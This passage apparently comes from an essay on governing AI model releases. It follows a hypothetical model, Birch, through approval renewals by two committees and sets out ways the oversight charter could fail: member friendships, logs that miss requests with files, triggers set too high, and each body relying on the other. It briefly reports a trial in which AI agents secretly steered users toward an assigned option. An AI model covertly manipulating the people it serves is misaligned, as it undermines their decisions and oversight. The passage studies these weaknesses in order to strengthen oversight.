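To renew the approval, the release committee has to look at what has changed since launch. Engineers have retrained Birch twice and added one tool, and they reported each change to both committees, as the charter requires. The committee also has to use fresh tests, because the old ones would only confirm its original view. It renews the approval by five votes to two. The dissenters object that testers have attacked the filter in only three languages.

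The review committee can't renew an approval, because that would make it an approver. It can object, which would send the matter to the directors. It votes four to one not to object, on condition that testers cover ten languages within 30 days. Its members have accepted some responsibility for Birch. If a leak in an untested language appears on day 100, they will have to ask whether they should have objected. The charter has reduced self-review without eliminating it, and the directors could reduce it further by replacing some members each year.

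A 90-day limit would also give a developer with five models on sale about 20 renewals a year, and members could start approving them without reading the files. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest counting how many decisions change after a challenge. If a year of renewals produced no changes, the directors should check a few of the files themselves, although the models might be excellent.

### How the charter could fail

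The limit on shared members doesn't cover friendships. Suppose two of the review committee's five voting members used to work for the head of product and always side with her. If she opposed restricting a model, the other three would have to be unanimous to restrict it. If each of those three independently had a 60 percent chance of voting for the restriction, it would pass 22 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent if all five members voted that way. The directors could ask members to declare close working relationships and could bar anyone who had recently left the release committee, but they couldn't exclude every friendship in a small field where most experts know one another.

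Missing data could do more damage, even if nobody meant to hide it. If requests with files had been stored in a separate system and the analyst had sampled only the rest, she would have seen a failure rate of 2.3 percent on day 20, and the trigger would not have gone off. Monitors could test for gaps by sending 50 known harmful requests through every route into the model and checking that all 50 appear in the logs. They need this test even more for internal deployment. Members of the public complain about a released model, but *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that internal use gives outsiders no comparable signals. An outside monitor would therefore learn only what the company disclosed.

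The company might also set its triggers too high to be useful. If Birch's trigger were 100 failures in 1,000, a filter with a true failure rate of 8 percent would set it off in only about 1 percent of weeks. The filter would probably leak well above its limit for the whole 90 days, even though everyone followed the rules. The review committee should therefore have to agree to each trigger before launch, after seeing how often it would catch a leak of a given size. Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact", so the company should also rehearse a pause.

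Finally, each body could become less careful because it expects the other to catch problems. Schuett and colleagues warn that teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they expect an ethics board to do it. The charter could require the approving body to list the dangers that each approval leaves to monitoring, and require the monitoring lead to confirm in writing that her staff can detect them.

The two committees could also depend on the same AI system to summarise their evidence. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a trial in which AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and the people using them chose that option 86 percent of the time. If one system wrote both committees' briefings and played down the requests with files, 12 people could vote separately and still make the same mistake. At least one member of each committee should read some of the raw requests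 before voting.
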